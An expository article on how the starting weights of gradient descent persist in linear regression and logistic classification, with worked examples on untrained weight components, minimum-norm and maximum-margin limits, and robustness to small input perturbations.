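# How the starting point of gradient descent shapes the weights of a linear model

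## What does a linear model learn, and which input directions are irrelevant to it?

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the products to produce a single number. Gradient descent, the usual way to learn the weights from examples, starts with some initial weights and improves them in many small steps. Often the examples do not determine all the weights, so the final weights depend partly on the initial ones. This does little harm when new inputs resemble the examples, but it matters more when someone deliberately alters the inputs, because a weight that training never corrected can still affect the output.

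### The model and its training

Write the inputs as a vector x with d entries and the weights as a vector w of the same length. The output is

f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

For a greyscale image, x might hold the brightness of each pixel. Many textbooks add a constant b to the output. An extra input that always equals 1 has the same effect, because its weight acts as b. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) use this method in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, so the formula w·x covers models with and without a constant.

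In regression, the label y is a quantity, such as a price, and the output is the prediction. In two-class classification, the label is +1 or −1, and the sign of the output is the prediction. The inputs with w·x = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a line when x has two coordinates and a flat surface of higher dimension when it has more.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly a given w fits the n training examples. For regression the usual choice is the squared loss, which He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, write as

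L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

It equals zero exactly when the model reproduces every label. For classification the usual choice is the logistic loss,

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)).

The product yᵢ w·xᵢ is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. The logistic loss is about 0.05 when the product is 3, 0.69 when it is 0, and 3.05 when it is −3. Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that the loss stays above zero however large the product is. The logistic loss can therefore only approach zero, unlike the squared loss, which can reach it.

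Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one update:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L(w_t).

The gradient ∇L contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. If a model has one input, and the input and label both always equal 1, the loss is ½(w − 1)² and its slope is w − 1. Starting from 0 with η = ½, the weight goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on towards 1. With η = 3, it goes to 3, −3, 9 and so on, moving further from 1 at each step. Theorems about gradient descent therefore assume a small enough step size, and many are about gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because it is easier to analyse. Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient from a few randomly chosen examples instead of all of them.

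Gradient descent begins from a vector w₀, called the initialisation or starting point. Its scale is the typical size of its entries. In neural networks, which stack many weighted sums with nonlinear steps between them, practitioners draw w₀ at random.

### Why many weight vectors fit the same data

Each regression example gives one linear equation in the weights. Suppose a model has two inputs and a single training example, x = (1, 1) with y = 2. Any w with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it exactly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). These weights can still give different predictions on new inputs. On (1, −1), for example, the weights (1, 1) give 0 and the weights (5, −3) give 8.

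*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) writes an exact fit as a solution of Xw = y, where the rows of X are the training inputs and y holds their labels. If the rows are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and there are more weights than rows, the system has infinitely many solutions whatever the labels are. With d independent examples and d weights, there is only one solution. In classification, too, having more weights than independent examples leaves infinitely many directions of w that label every example correctly. Even with fewer weights, more than one direction usually works, because a boundary with a gap between it and each group can tilt slightly without touching either.

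Two subspaces describe the freedom that remains in regression. The data subspace is the set of all linear combinations of the training inputs. Its orthogonal complement contains every vector u at right angles to all of them, so that u·xᵢ = 0 for each i. If r of the training inputs are independent, the data subspace has dimension r and the complement has dimension d − r. For any u in the complement,

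(w + u)·xᵢ = w·xᵢ + u·xᵢ = w·xᵢ,

so adding u to the weights changes no training output and no training loss. Conversely, two exact fits can differ only by such a u. The full set of exact fits is therefore one fit plus the whole complement. In the two-input example the data subspace is the diagonal through (1, 1), the complement is the line through (1, −1), and the exact fits are (1 + t, 1 − t) for every number t.

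Every weight vector splits in exactly one way into a part in the data subspace and a part in the complement. The part of the starting weights in the complement is called the untrained component because plain gradient descent never changes it.

Implicit bias is a training algorithm's preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well, when no term in the loss creates that preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists it among the organising questions of deep learning theory. The minimum-norm solution, which comes up constantly, is the exact fit of smallest length. In the example it is (1, 1), because the squared length of (1 + t, 1 − t) is 2 + 2t², which is smallest at t = 0. A designer can also add an explicit preference to the loss with a weight-norm penalty, a term that grows with the size of the weights. The penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_d²) is called ridge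 in statistics. It is also called weight decay because, under plain gradient descent, it shrinks every weight by the factor 1 − ηλ at each step.

### Absent, weakly varying and fully varying directions

An input direction is irrelevant if it does not help predict the label. It may be a single input, such as one pixel, or a fixed combination of several. In the setup of He and colleagues, the label depends only on one block of coordinates, and the remaining coordinates carry at most noise. They stress that the usual models and training algorithms do not account for this. The model has a weight for every coordinate, and what happens to the weights on the irrelevant coordinates depends on how much the corresponding inputs vary during training.

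Some directions are irrelevant because every training example has zero component along them. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every image, so the weight on such a "dead pixel" is always multiplied by zero during training. A direction can also be absent from the data when no single input is constant. If two inputs are always equal, their difference is always zero, so the direction (1, −1) lies in the orthogonal complement of the data's span. Izmailov and colleagues extend the point to any linear dependence among inputs, including those with a constant term. For example, if three percentages always sum to 100 and the model also has an input that always equals 1, the combination (1, 1,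 1, −100) is zero on every training example.

A direction can be absent from the training data and still be relevant. Fifty examples span at most fifty directions, so a model with a hundred inputs has at least fifty absent directions, and some of them may matter a great deal in the wider population. Izmailov and colleagues note this risk for very small training sets. We need knowledge from outside the data to say that a dead pixel is irrelevant. For example, we know that a person who sees a 7 with one grey corner pixel still reads it as a 7.

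The data vary only weakly along other directions. To cover this case, He and colleagues multiply the noise coordinates by a number σ, which removes these directions from the data when σ = 0. When σ is small and positive, each example has a small component along them, so the training loss depends slightly on their weights. Image data have many weakly varying directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the data vary along each. In MNIST, whose 28-by-28 images have 784 input values each, 153 directions hold 95% of the variance. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each, 216 directions hold the same share. The remaining directions, which make up most of the input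 space in both cases, hold the other 5%.

The directions that account for the last 5% of the variance can still be relevant. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) considers classes that overlap along the strongly varying directions and can be separated only along the weakly varying ones. For example, two groups of points might both be spread from −10 to 10 on the first input, with the second input at +0.1 for one group and −0.1 for the other. The second input then accounts for almost none of the variance but all of the difference between the classes.

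Finally, a direction can vary fully and still have nothing to do with the label, like a coin toss recorded next to each example. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) use one family of models to cover both this case and that of a direction that never varies. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the two cloud centres differ only in the first k coordinates. The other d − k coordinates contain noise as strong as that in the first k in one version, and are exactly zero in the other. The best possible classifier needs only the first k coordinates in both versions. Putting weight on the others lowers accuracy on ordinary test data in the noisy version but has no effect on it in the version with zeros, so test accuracy cannot reveal the bad weights there.

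### Perturbations and the distance to the boundary

How easily someone can push an input across the decision boundary depends on how one measures the push. Three norms, or measures of size, are common. The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the L2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is its largest absolute entry. The vector (3, −4) has L1 norm 7, L2 norm 5 and L-infinity norm 4. A limit of ε on the L-infinity norm lets an attacker change every entry of the input at once, each by at most ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) motivates this limit with digital images, which often store only 8 bits per pixel, and a sensible classifier should not react to changes too small for the sensor to record.

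Faghri and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as a vector δ of norm at most ε that changes the model's prediction. Suggala and colleagues find this too loose, since a small change can sometimes alter what the image really shows, in which case the prediction should change. They require that the model classify x correctly, that x and x + δ have the same true label, and that the model misclassify x + δ. For images, the true label is the one a human would give. Moving an input along an irrelevant direction doesn't change its true label, so a perturbation in that direction always meets the second condition. Melamed and colleagues add a geometric reason why this holds for absent directions. A shift perpendicular to the data subspace moves the input further from all real examples, including those of the other class.

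A perturbation δ changes a linear model's output by w·δ, and the largest change that a perturbation of norm 1 can cause is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. If the limit is on the L-infinity norm, the attacker sets every entry of δ to +1 or −1 to match the sign of the corresponding weight, and the terms add up to the L1 norm of w. Under an L2 limit, the best δ points along w, and the dual norm is also the L2 norm. Under an L1 limit, the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the input with the largest weight in absolute value, so the dual norm is the L-infinity norm.

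The distance to the boundary follows in two steps. To reach w·(x + δ) = 0, the perturbation must change the output by |w·x|. A perturbation of size ε changes it by at most ε‖w‖\*. The smallest sufficient size is therefore

distance = |w·x| / ‖w‖\*.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves this formula for the whole family of norms that includes these three, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) also gives the perturbation that attains it. Take w = (3, −4) and x = (2, −1), so w·x = 10.

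| Limit on the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Distance | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7 | 1.43 | (−1.43, 1.43) |
| L2 | 5 | 2 | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| L1 | 4 | 2.5 | (0, 2.5) |

Doubling w doubles both the output and the dual norm of w, so an input's distance from the decision boundary does not change. A large output therefore doesn't show that the input is far from the boundary, because large weights can also produce it. For a classifier that gets every training example right, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Some authors, including Melamed and colleagues, use "margin" for the smallest value of yᵢ f(xᵢ), without dividing by any norm, and the two quantities can rank models differently.

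### The running example

A small dataset with 101 inputs per example is enough to work through most of these ideas by hand. The first input equals the label, which is +1 or −1. The other 100 are zero in every training example, like dead pixels. Each of those 100 inputs has a starting weight of +0.1 or −0.1, with the sign chosen at random.

The training set contains only two distinct inputs, (1, 0, …, 0) and its negative, so there is one independent example for 101 weights. The data subspace is the axis of the first input coordinate, and its orthogonal complement has 100 dimensions. Under the squared loss, a weight vector fits the data exactly if its first entry is 1, whatever the other 100 are. The starting values of those 100 weights have an L-infinity norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 10.

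The value 0.1 is realistic. Melamed and colleagues analyse the standard random start, which draws each first-layer weight with variance 1/d, so with d = 101 inputs a typical weight has size 0.0995. In one of their constructions, Suggala and colleagues give the useless inputs weights of ±1/√(d − k), which is exactly ±0.1 when d = 101 and k = 1.

Changing the data in the same example gives the other cases. If each of the hundred inputs is randomly +0.01 or −0.01, they become weakly varying directions. If a coin toss sets each input to +1 or −1, they vary as much as the label but still carry no information about it.

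## Where does gradient descent end up when many weight vectors fit the data?

Under the squared loss, gradient descent ends at the weight vector closest to its starting point among those that fit the data exactly. Training corrects the part of the weights in the data subspace and leaves the rest, the untrained component, unchanged. That component affects a prediction only when the new input lies at least partly outside the data subspace, so the harm it does depends on the distribution of new inputs.

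### Every step is a combination of the training inputs

The gradient of the squared loss is

∇L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each term is one training input multiplied by a number, the model's current error on that example, so the sum lies in the data subspace for any w. One step of gradient descent subtracts η times this sum from the weights. The change in the weights therefore lies in the data subspace too, as does the total change after any number of steps. Starting from w₀, training can reach only points that differ from w₀ by a linear combination of training inputs.

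*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses this argument for every loss that is smallest at a single finite output. Examples are the squared loss and the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than the square when errors are large. The logistic loss has no such output and needs a separate treatment.

In the two-input example, where x = (1, 1) and y = 2, suppose the weights start at (3, 0), which gives an output of 3 and an error of 1. The gradient is (1, 1), and with η = 0.25 the weights go to (2.75, −0.25), then (2.625, −0.375), and on towards (2.5, −0.5). Both weights change by the same amount at every step, so their difference stays at 3. This means that the component of the weights along (1, −1), the direction at right angles to the training input, stays fixed.

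The same rule holds for stochastic gradient descent, because a gradient computed from a few examples is a combination of those inputs and so lies in the data subspace. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) uses the rule to drop the orthogonal component from its analysis and add it back at the end. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the rule as a mild form of implicit regularisation, since gradient descent at least does not enlarge the orthogonal component.

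### The limit is the exact fit closest to the start

An exact fit is again a solution of Xw = y, with the training inputs as the rows of X. After training, the weights have the form w₀ + Xᵀa, where each entry of the vector a is the amount of one training input that training has added. If these weights fit the data exactly, then

X(w₀ + Xᵀa) = y, and so XXᵀa = y − Xw₀.

When the training inputs are independent, XXᵀ has an inverse and this equation has one solution, a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀). The matrix Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of X, written X⁺. Putting a back into w₀ + Xᵀa gives the limit:

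w∞ = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀) = X⁺y + (I − X⁺X)w₀.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The matrix X⁺X keeps the part of a vector that lies in the data subspace and removes the rest, so (I − X⁺X)w₀ is the untrained component. The other term, X⁺y, depends only on the data. In the two-input example, X⁺y is (1, 1) and the untrained component of (3, 0) is (1.5, −1.5). Their sum is (2.5, −0.5), the point the steps above were approaching.

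The formula also holds when the training inputs are linearly dependent, since X still has a pseudoinverse. It holds even when no weight vector fits the data exactly, for instance because two identical inputs have different labels. X⁺y is then the shortest of the weight vectors that minimize the loss. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the limit in this general form, as the minimum-norm solution plus the part of w₀ perpendicular to the data.

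To see that w∞ is the exact fit closest to w₀, take any other exact fit v. Two exact fits differ by a vector u in the orthogonal complement, so v = w∞ + u, and

v − w₀ = (w∞ − w₀) + u.

The first part on the right lies in the data subspace and u is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras,

‖v − w₀‖² = ‖w∞ − w₀‖² + ‖u‖²,

which is larger than ‖w∞ − w₀‖² unless u is zero. If w₀ = 0, the closest exact fit to the start is the shortest one, so gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution without any term in the loss that asks for small weights. From any other start, the squared length of the final weights is the squared length of X⁺y plus that of the untrained component. The result is not new: *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) credits it to a 1996 work by Engl and colleagues.

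Neither the step size nor the number of examples per step appears in the formula. As Gunasekar and colleagues point out, neither affects the final weights, provided that training reaches an exact fit.

For stochastic gradient descent, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves convergence using an older algorithm, the randomised Kaczmarz method. This method picks one training example at random and moves the weights along that example's input until the model fits it, then picks another. On a linear system, this is essentially stochastic gradient descent with a particular step size. If an exact fit exists, the average error shrinks exponentially, and weights that start at zero converge to the minimum-norm solution. In the two-input example, a single Kaczmarz step moves the weights from (3, 0) to (2.5, −0.5).

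### How fast training corrects each direction

The argument so far assumes that gradient descent converges. Looking at one direction at a time proves it, and also gives the speed. Let w\* be any exact fit, so that yᵢ = w\*·xᵢ for every example. The gradient becomes

∇L(w) = S(w − w\*), with S = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

S is the covariance matrix of the data if each input coordinate averages zero over the training examples, and we use the name even when they don't. It has d perpendicular eigenvectors, which are vectors v that S only rescales, so Sv = λv. If v has length 1, the eigenvalue λ is the average of (v·xᵢ)² over the training examples, so it measures how strongly the data vary along v. It is zero exactly when every training input is perpendicular to v.

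Now let e_t = v·(w_t − w\*) be the error of the weights along v after t steps. The gradient's component along v is λe_t, so one update gives

e_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ) e_t, and therefore e_t = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ e₀.

Where λ is positive, the error shrinks to zero as long as η is below 2/λ. The step size must therefore be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, because above that the weights overshoot by more at each step. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives the same condition for its limit formula, adjusted for a different scaling of the loss. Where λ is zero, the factor is 1, so the error never changes.

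With η = 0.5, four eigenvalues give very different speeds:

| Eigenvalue λ | Factor per step | Error left after 100 steps | Steps needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | practically none | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 61% | 139 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 | 99.5% | 13,863 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | never halves |

After a few hundred training steps, the weights along the third direction would still be close to where they started, even though the loss depends on them. Distinguishing that direction from the fourth would require more steps or rescaled inputs.

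### The running example, trained to the end

In the dataset with 101 inputs, the first axis is an eigenvector with λ = 1, and the axes of the hundred dead inputs have λ = 0. Suppose the first weight also starts at 0.1. With η = 0.5, it moves to 0.55, 0.775 and 0.8875 in the first three steps and reaches 0.999 after ten. The other hundred weights stay at +0.1 or −0.1 however long training continues.

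The final weight vector is (1, ±0.1, …, ±0.1), with a length of about 1.41. The minimum-norm solution is (1, 0, …, 0), with a length of 1.

He and colleagues state the same result for linear regression on data that lie exactly in a subspace. They split the weights into w_x, which acts on the coordinates inside the subspace, and w_y, which acts on those outside it. The outside coordinates are zero in every example, so the derivative of the loss with respect to w_y is zero and gradient descent never changes w_y. The trained model's slope in the directions leaving the subspace therefore equals the starting value of w_y. They also show that the model's output at a point off the subspace differs from its output at the nearest point in the subspace by at most the length of this slope times the distance between the two points. In the running example the slope has length 1, so moving an input a distance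 of 0.5 from the subspace can shift the output by up to 0.5, half the size of the label.

### Too few examples: the starting weights raise test error

In the running example, the directions missing from the training data don't help predict the label, and new inputs never vary along them. When the training set is too small to cover all the directions that matter, new inputs do vary along some of the missing directions, and those directions help predict the label.

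*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) analyses this case using two linear models. The "teacher" has random weights of variance σ_w² and labels random inputs, with noise of variance σ_ε² added to the labels. The "student" starts from random weights of variance σ₀² and learns from these examples by gradient descent. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate, where d is the number of weights, so they vary equally in every direction and have an average squared length of 1. How much the student can learn depends on α = n/d, the ratio of examples to weights.

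When α is below 1, a fraction 1 − α of the directions have a zero eigenvalue. Advani and Saxe call the space they form the frozen subspace; it is the orthogonal complement of the data subspace. For data with little label noise, they predict an average squared error on new inputs of about

(σ₀² + σ_w²)(1 − α) + σ_ε².

The first term comes only from the frozen directions. Along each one, the student keeps its random starting weight and the teacher has an unrelated random weight, so the squared difference between the two weights is σ₀² + σ_w² on average. A new input has variance 1/d along each direction, and there are (1 − α)d frozen directions. The first term is the product of these three quantities. The last term, σ_ε², is the noise in the new labels, which no model can predict.

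With 150 examples, 300 inputs, no label noise and σ_w² = 1, a student that starts at zero ends with a test error of 0.5, because it still lacks the teacher's weights in half of the directions. If its starting weights have variance 1, the test error is 1, the same as for a model that always outputs zero. With a starting variance of 4, the test error is 2.5, which is much worse than always outputting zero.

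With enough examples, the starting weights no longer affect the error. For α above 1 there are no frozen directions, and the predicted error is σ_ε²α/(α − 1), which does not depend on σ₀. At α = 1 the error still depends on the starting weights through a term √(σ₀² + σ_w²)·σ_ε. No direction is frozen there, but many eigenvalues are close to zero. Training to convergence along those directions would fit the label noise, so it is best to stop before the influence of the starting weights has fully decayed.

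To check their equations, Advani and Saxe simulated students with 300 inputs at α = ½, 1 and 2, with 20 trials. The measured training and test errors matched the predicted curves throughout training. Those runs started from zero weights, so they support the account of learning speeds more directly than they support the formula for the starting scale. In another plot, which compares several starting scales, larger scales led to clearly higher test error when examples were scarce.

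An expanded version of the paper under the same title, by Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), adds a case closer to practice. The student passes its inputs through a layer of fixed random weights and a nonlinear step, then trains only the weights on the resulting features, so it is still linear in those features. With 50 examples, large starting weights raised the test error of a student with 200 features, which has frozen directions because it has more weights than examples. They did not hurt a student with 10 features, which has no frozen directions.

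The frozen subspace also limits overfitting, and this benefit is the main subject of both versions. Label noise cannot change the weights in directions without data, so adding more weights than the examples can determine does not give the model more room to overfit. Advani and colleagues use this to explain why very large models can predict well, provided their starting weights are small.

### Minnorm training removes the dependence on the start

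If the untrained component causes the extra test error, removing it should make the starting scale irrelevant. In *Minnorm training*, Bansal, Advani and colleagues (2018) tested this with an algorithm that searches for the smallest weights that fit every training example exactly.

Their method gives each example a Lagrange multiplier, a number that accumulates the model's errors on that example during training. For a single-layer linear model, each update shrinks all the weights by a fixed fraction and adds the training inputs in proportion to their multipliers and current errors. The added inputs lie in the data subspace, so they don't affect the untrained component, which decays towards zero. Inside the data subspace, the multipliers keep changing until every error is zero, at which point the added inputs exactly offset the shrinkage. In the running example, with a shrinkage of 1% per step,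 the hundred weights would fall from ±0.1 to below ±0.001 in about 460 steps, while the first weight would still settle at 1. A ridge penalty also shrinks the untrained component, but it pulls the final weights slightly away from an exact fit.

Bansal and colleagues tested Minnorm training on the teacher's task from Advani and Saxe, with 150 examples. The student was a linear network with three layers and 300 hidden units, which multiplies several weight matrices together but still outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. They varied the starting scale and averaged over 20 runs. The final test error depended on the starting scale under ordinary gradient descent, but not under Minnorm training. The Minnorm error also matched that of a model from which they had deleted the frozen weights by hand, which is good evidence that those weights caused the extra error under ordinary gradient descent.

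The result matters in practice because layered linear networks train fastest when their starting weights are fairly large, but ordinary gradient descent then gives a higher test error. Bansal and colleagues describe a starting scale of 1 as the best practice of the time.

They also trained a nonlinear network with two hidden layers on 50,000 MNIST digits. Minnorm training reached a test error of 1.46%, averaged over ten runs, against 1.82% for plain stochastic gradient descent and 1.74% with weight decay. This experiment did not isolate the effect of the frozen directions, so the gain may come from smaller weights in general. The method also depends on correct labels, because a model that must fit every example exactly reproduces any labeling mistakes.

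### Confined data: test error cannot reveal the starting weights

He and colleagues and Advani and Saxe describe the same untrained component, yet it has no effect on ordinary test error in the first setting and a large effect in the second. The difference lies in the new inputs. Let u be the untrained component and let x⊥ be the part of a new input x that lies outside the data subspace. The untrained component adds

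u·x = u·x⊥

to the output. If the entries of the starting weights are independent with mean zero and variance σ₀², the average square of this contribution is

σ₀² × (average squared length of x⊥).

Advani and colleagues derive this term, in matrix form, as the effect of the starting weights on the test error of their random-feature model.

When full-dimensional data has too few samples, x⊥ is large. In the Gaussian setting its average squared length is 1 − α, which gives the term σ₀²(1 − α) in the earlier formula. The resulting error shows up on an ordinary test set drawn from the same source as the training data, and collecting more examples reduces it. The frozen subspace disappears once there are as many independent examples as weights.

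If the data lie exactly in a subspace and the training examples span it, x⊥ is zero for every new input from the same source, so the term vanishes whatever σ₀ is. In the running example, the test error would be zero whether the starting weights on the dead inputs were ±100, ±0.1 or zero. Training on more examples with zeros in the same hundred places would not change those hundred weights. He and colleagues note that researchers usually evaluate machine learning models on data from the same subspace, and therefore treat the slope off the subspace as a question of out-of-distribution error, meaning error on inputs unlike the training inputs.

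Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, found a similar pattern in trained neural networks. Along many directions, a small change to the starting weights was still there, almost unaltered, after training. It had virtually no effect on the network's outputs for ordinary inputs but did change them for inputs far from the training distribution.

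For a linear model, anyone with the weights and the training inputs can measure the untrained component by computing (I − X⁺X)w after training. In the running example, this returns the hundred weights of ±0.1. Applying the same projection to held-out inputs distinguishes the two cases. If (I − X⁺X)x is clearly different from zero for typical held-out inputs, the training set was too small, and the test error already includes the error caused by the untrained component. If it is zero for all of them, the test error contains no information about that component, which can affect the model's predictions only on inputs outside the span of the training inputs, such as those an attacker might construct.

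## Does the starting point stop mattering in classification?

If some weight vector classifies all the training data correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually brings the weights to the same direction, wherever they start. The untrained component remains, but it becomes relatively small because the rest of the weight vector grows without limit. This growth is so slow that the starting weights can still matter at the end of any realistic training run. If no weight vector classifies all the data correctly, the weights usually stop growing and the starting point has a permanent effect, as in regression.

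### Why the weights never settle

A dataset is linearly separable if some weight vector v classifies every example correctly, so that yᵢ v·xᵢ > 0 for each i. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that data are usually separable when there are far more weights than examples. This is because some weight vector then usually fits the labels +1 and −1 exactly, which gives the right sign on every example.

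On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite w. Doubling v doubles every product yᵢ v·xᵢ, which lowers the loss on every example, and doubling it again lowers the loss further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, turn this into a statement about training. The gradient is

∇L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ w·xᵢ)).

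The gradient's dot product with v is a sum of negative terms, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if every product yᵢ w·xᵢ tends to infinity. Therefore, from any starting point, the loss tends to zero and the length of w tends to infinity.

### The direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier

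The predicted classes depend only on the direction of w, and the direction does have a limit. Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps

w_t = ŵ log t + ρ_t,

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ ŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. For almost every dataset the remainder ρ_t stays bounded, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t. Dividing w_t by its length shows that its direction converges to that of ŵ. Neither the starting point nor the step size affects this limit, as long as the step size is small enough.

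The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin classifier. When the smallest product yᵢ w·xᵢ equals 1, the L2 distance from the boundary to the nearest training point is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest such vector has the largest margin. Faghri and colleagues use an older result from robust optimisation to show that this classifier withstands the largest L2 perturbations of the training points. The theorem therefore seems to imply that plain gradient descent leads to the most robust linear classifier from any start. Other optimisers can converge to other directions. If the constant b is the weight on an input that always equals 1, the minimised length includes b, so the result can differ slightly from a standard support vector machine, which leaves b out.

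Late in training, when every product yᵢ w·xᵢ is large, each example contributes its input multiplied by roughly exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) to the gradient. Suppose the products for two examples are 1 and 2. The second example has 37% as much influence as the first. If the weights become ten times longer, the products are 10 and 20, and the second example has only 0.005% as much influence. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, affect the updates. The sum of these updates grows without limit, so it becomes much larger than the starting weights and all earlier updates combined. The direction of w therefore approaches a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Soudry and colleagues point out that these are exactly the conditions that identify the maximum-margin classifier.

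Because of the same exponential, each update shrinks exponentially as the products increase, so after t steps the weights have grown only like log t. Each doubling of the number of steps adds about the same small amount. For almost every dataset, the difference between the direction of w and its limit shrinks like 1/log t, whereas the loss shrinks like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues conclude that the loss may have to become exponentially small before the direction is close to its limit.

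### The untrained component keeps its size

As in regression, the gradient of the logistic loss is a combination of the training inputs, so no gradient step can change the untrained component of the weights.

Suppose the input from the earlier two-input example, x = (1, 1), now has the label +1. If training starts from (3, 0), the weights always have the form (s + 1.5, s − 1.5), where s grows during training. At s = 10 they are (11.5, 8.5), and at s = 100 they are (101.5, 98.5). The difference between the weights stays at 3, while their direction approaches that of (1, 1).

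In the theorem, the remainder ρ_t includes the untrained component. In their proof for the case where the support vectors span the data, Soudry and colleagues show that the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the support vectors never changes and helps determine the limit of ρ_t. They also give an example with a single input (1, 0) and the exponential loss, exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ), which behaves like the logistic loss when yᵢ w·xᵢ is large. Under gradient flow, the first weight is log(t + exp(w₁(0))), where w₁(0) is its starting value, and the second weight never changes. This example shows that the 1/log t rate is the best possible general guarantee.

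### The running example: half the distance by 22,000, nine-tenths by 10³⁹

In the dataset with 101 inputs, both distinct examples give the product yᵢ w·xᵢ = w₁, so the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−w₁)). Gradient flow gives

dw₁/dt = 1 / (1 + exp(w₁)), and therefore exp(w₁) + w₁ = t + exp(w₁(0)) + w₁(0).

Reaching time t takes t/η steps, where η is the step size. When w₁ is large, it is close to log t.

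The other hundred weights stay at ±0.1, so together they have an L1 norm of 10 and an L2 norm of 1. The distance from a training point to the boundary is therefore w₁/(w₁ + 10) in the L-infinity norm and w₁/√(w₁² + 1) in the L2 norm. The maximum-margin classifier is (1, 0, …, 0), for which both distances are 1. If w₁ also starts at 0.1, training proceeds as follows.

| First weight | Time t | Training loss | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
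|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 152 | 0.0067 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.000045 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 1.2 × 10³⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.9999 | 0.90 |

The first row has the same weights as the squared-loss solution, where w₁ stops at 1 and the L-infinity distance stays at 0.09. Logistic regression passes that point almost at once and keeps improving. The L2 distance soon comes close to its maximum, but the L-infinity distance takes until a time of about e¹⁰, or 22,000, to reach half its maximum and until about e⁹⁰, or 10³⁹, to reach nine-tenths. At a step size of 1, that is about 10³⁹ steps, while a computer that had taken a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10²⁶.

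The time to reach a given L-infinity distance grows exponentially with the starting scale. Starting weights of ±0.01 on the hundred inputs have an L1 norm of 1, and the distance reaches 0.9 when w₁ = 9, at a time of about 8,100. With starting weights of ±0.2, the distance doesn't reach even 0.5 until a time of about 4.9 × 10⁸.

Rounding can end the process sooner. Between 8 and 16, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000001 apart, so the computer rounds away any update smaller than half that gap. With a step size of 1, the first weight would stop at about 14.6 after roughly two million steps, with an L-infinity distance of 0.59.

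### Non-separable data keep the starting weights relevant

Suppose that one label in ten in the running example is wrong. The loss becomes

0.9 log(1 + exp(−w₁)) + 0.1 log(1 + exp(w₁)),

because a large w₁ now makes the model confidently wrong on the mislabelled examples. The loss is smallest at w₁ = log 9, or about 2.2. The other hundred weights stay at ±0.1, so the L-infinity distance ends at 2.2/12.2 = 0.18, and further training cannot improve it. With one wrong label in a thousand, w₁ stops at 6.9 and the distance at 0.41.

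In *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) describe the general pattern. If every direction in the data subspace misclassifies some example, moving far enough in any of them raises the loss without bound. The loss then has a unique minimiser within the data subspace, and gradient descent converges to it. Ji and Telgarsky start from zero weights. From any other start, the limit is the same minimiser plus the untrained component, since that component affects neither the loss nor the updates. Both parts have a fixed size, so the untrained component's share of the weights does not shrink to zero as training continues.

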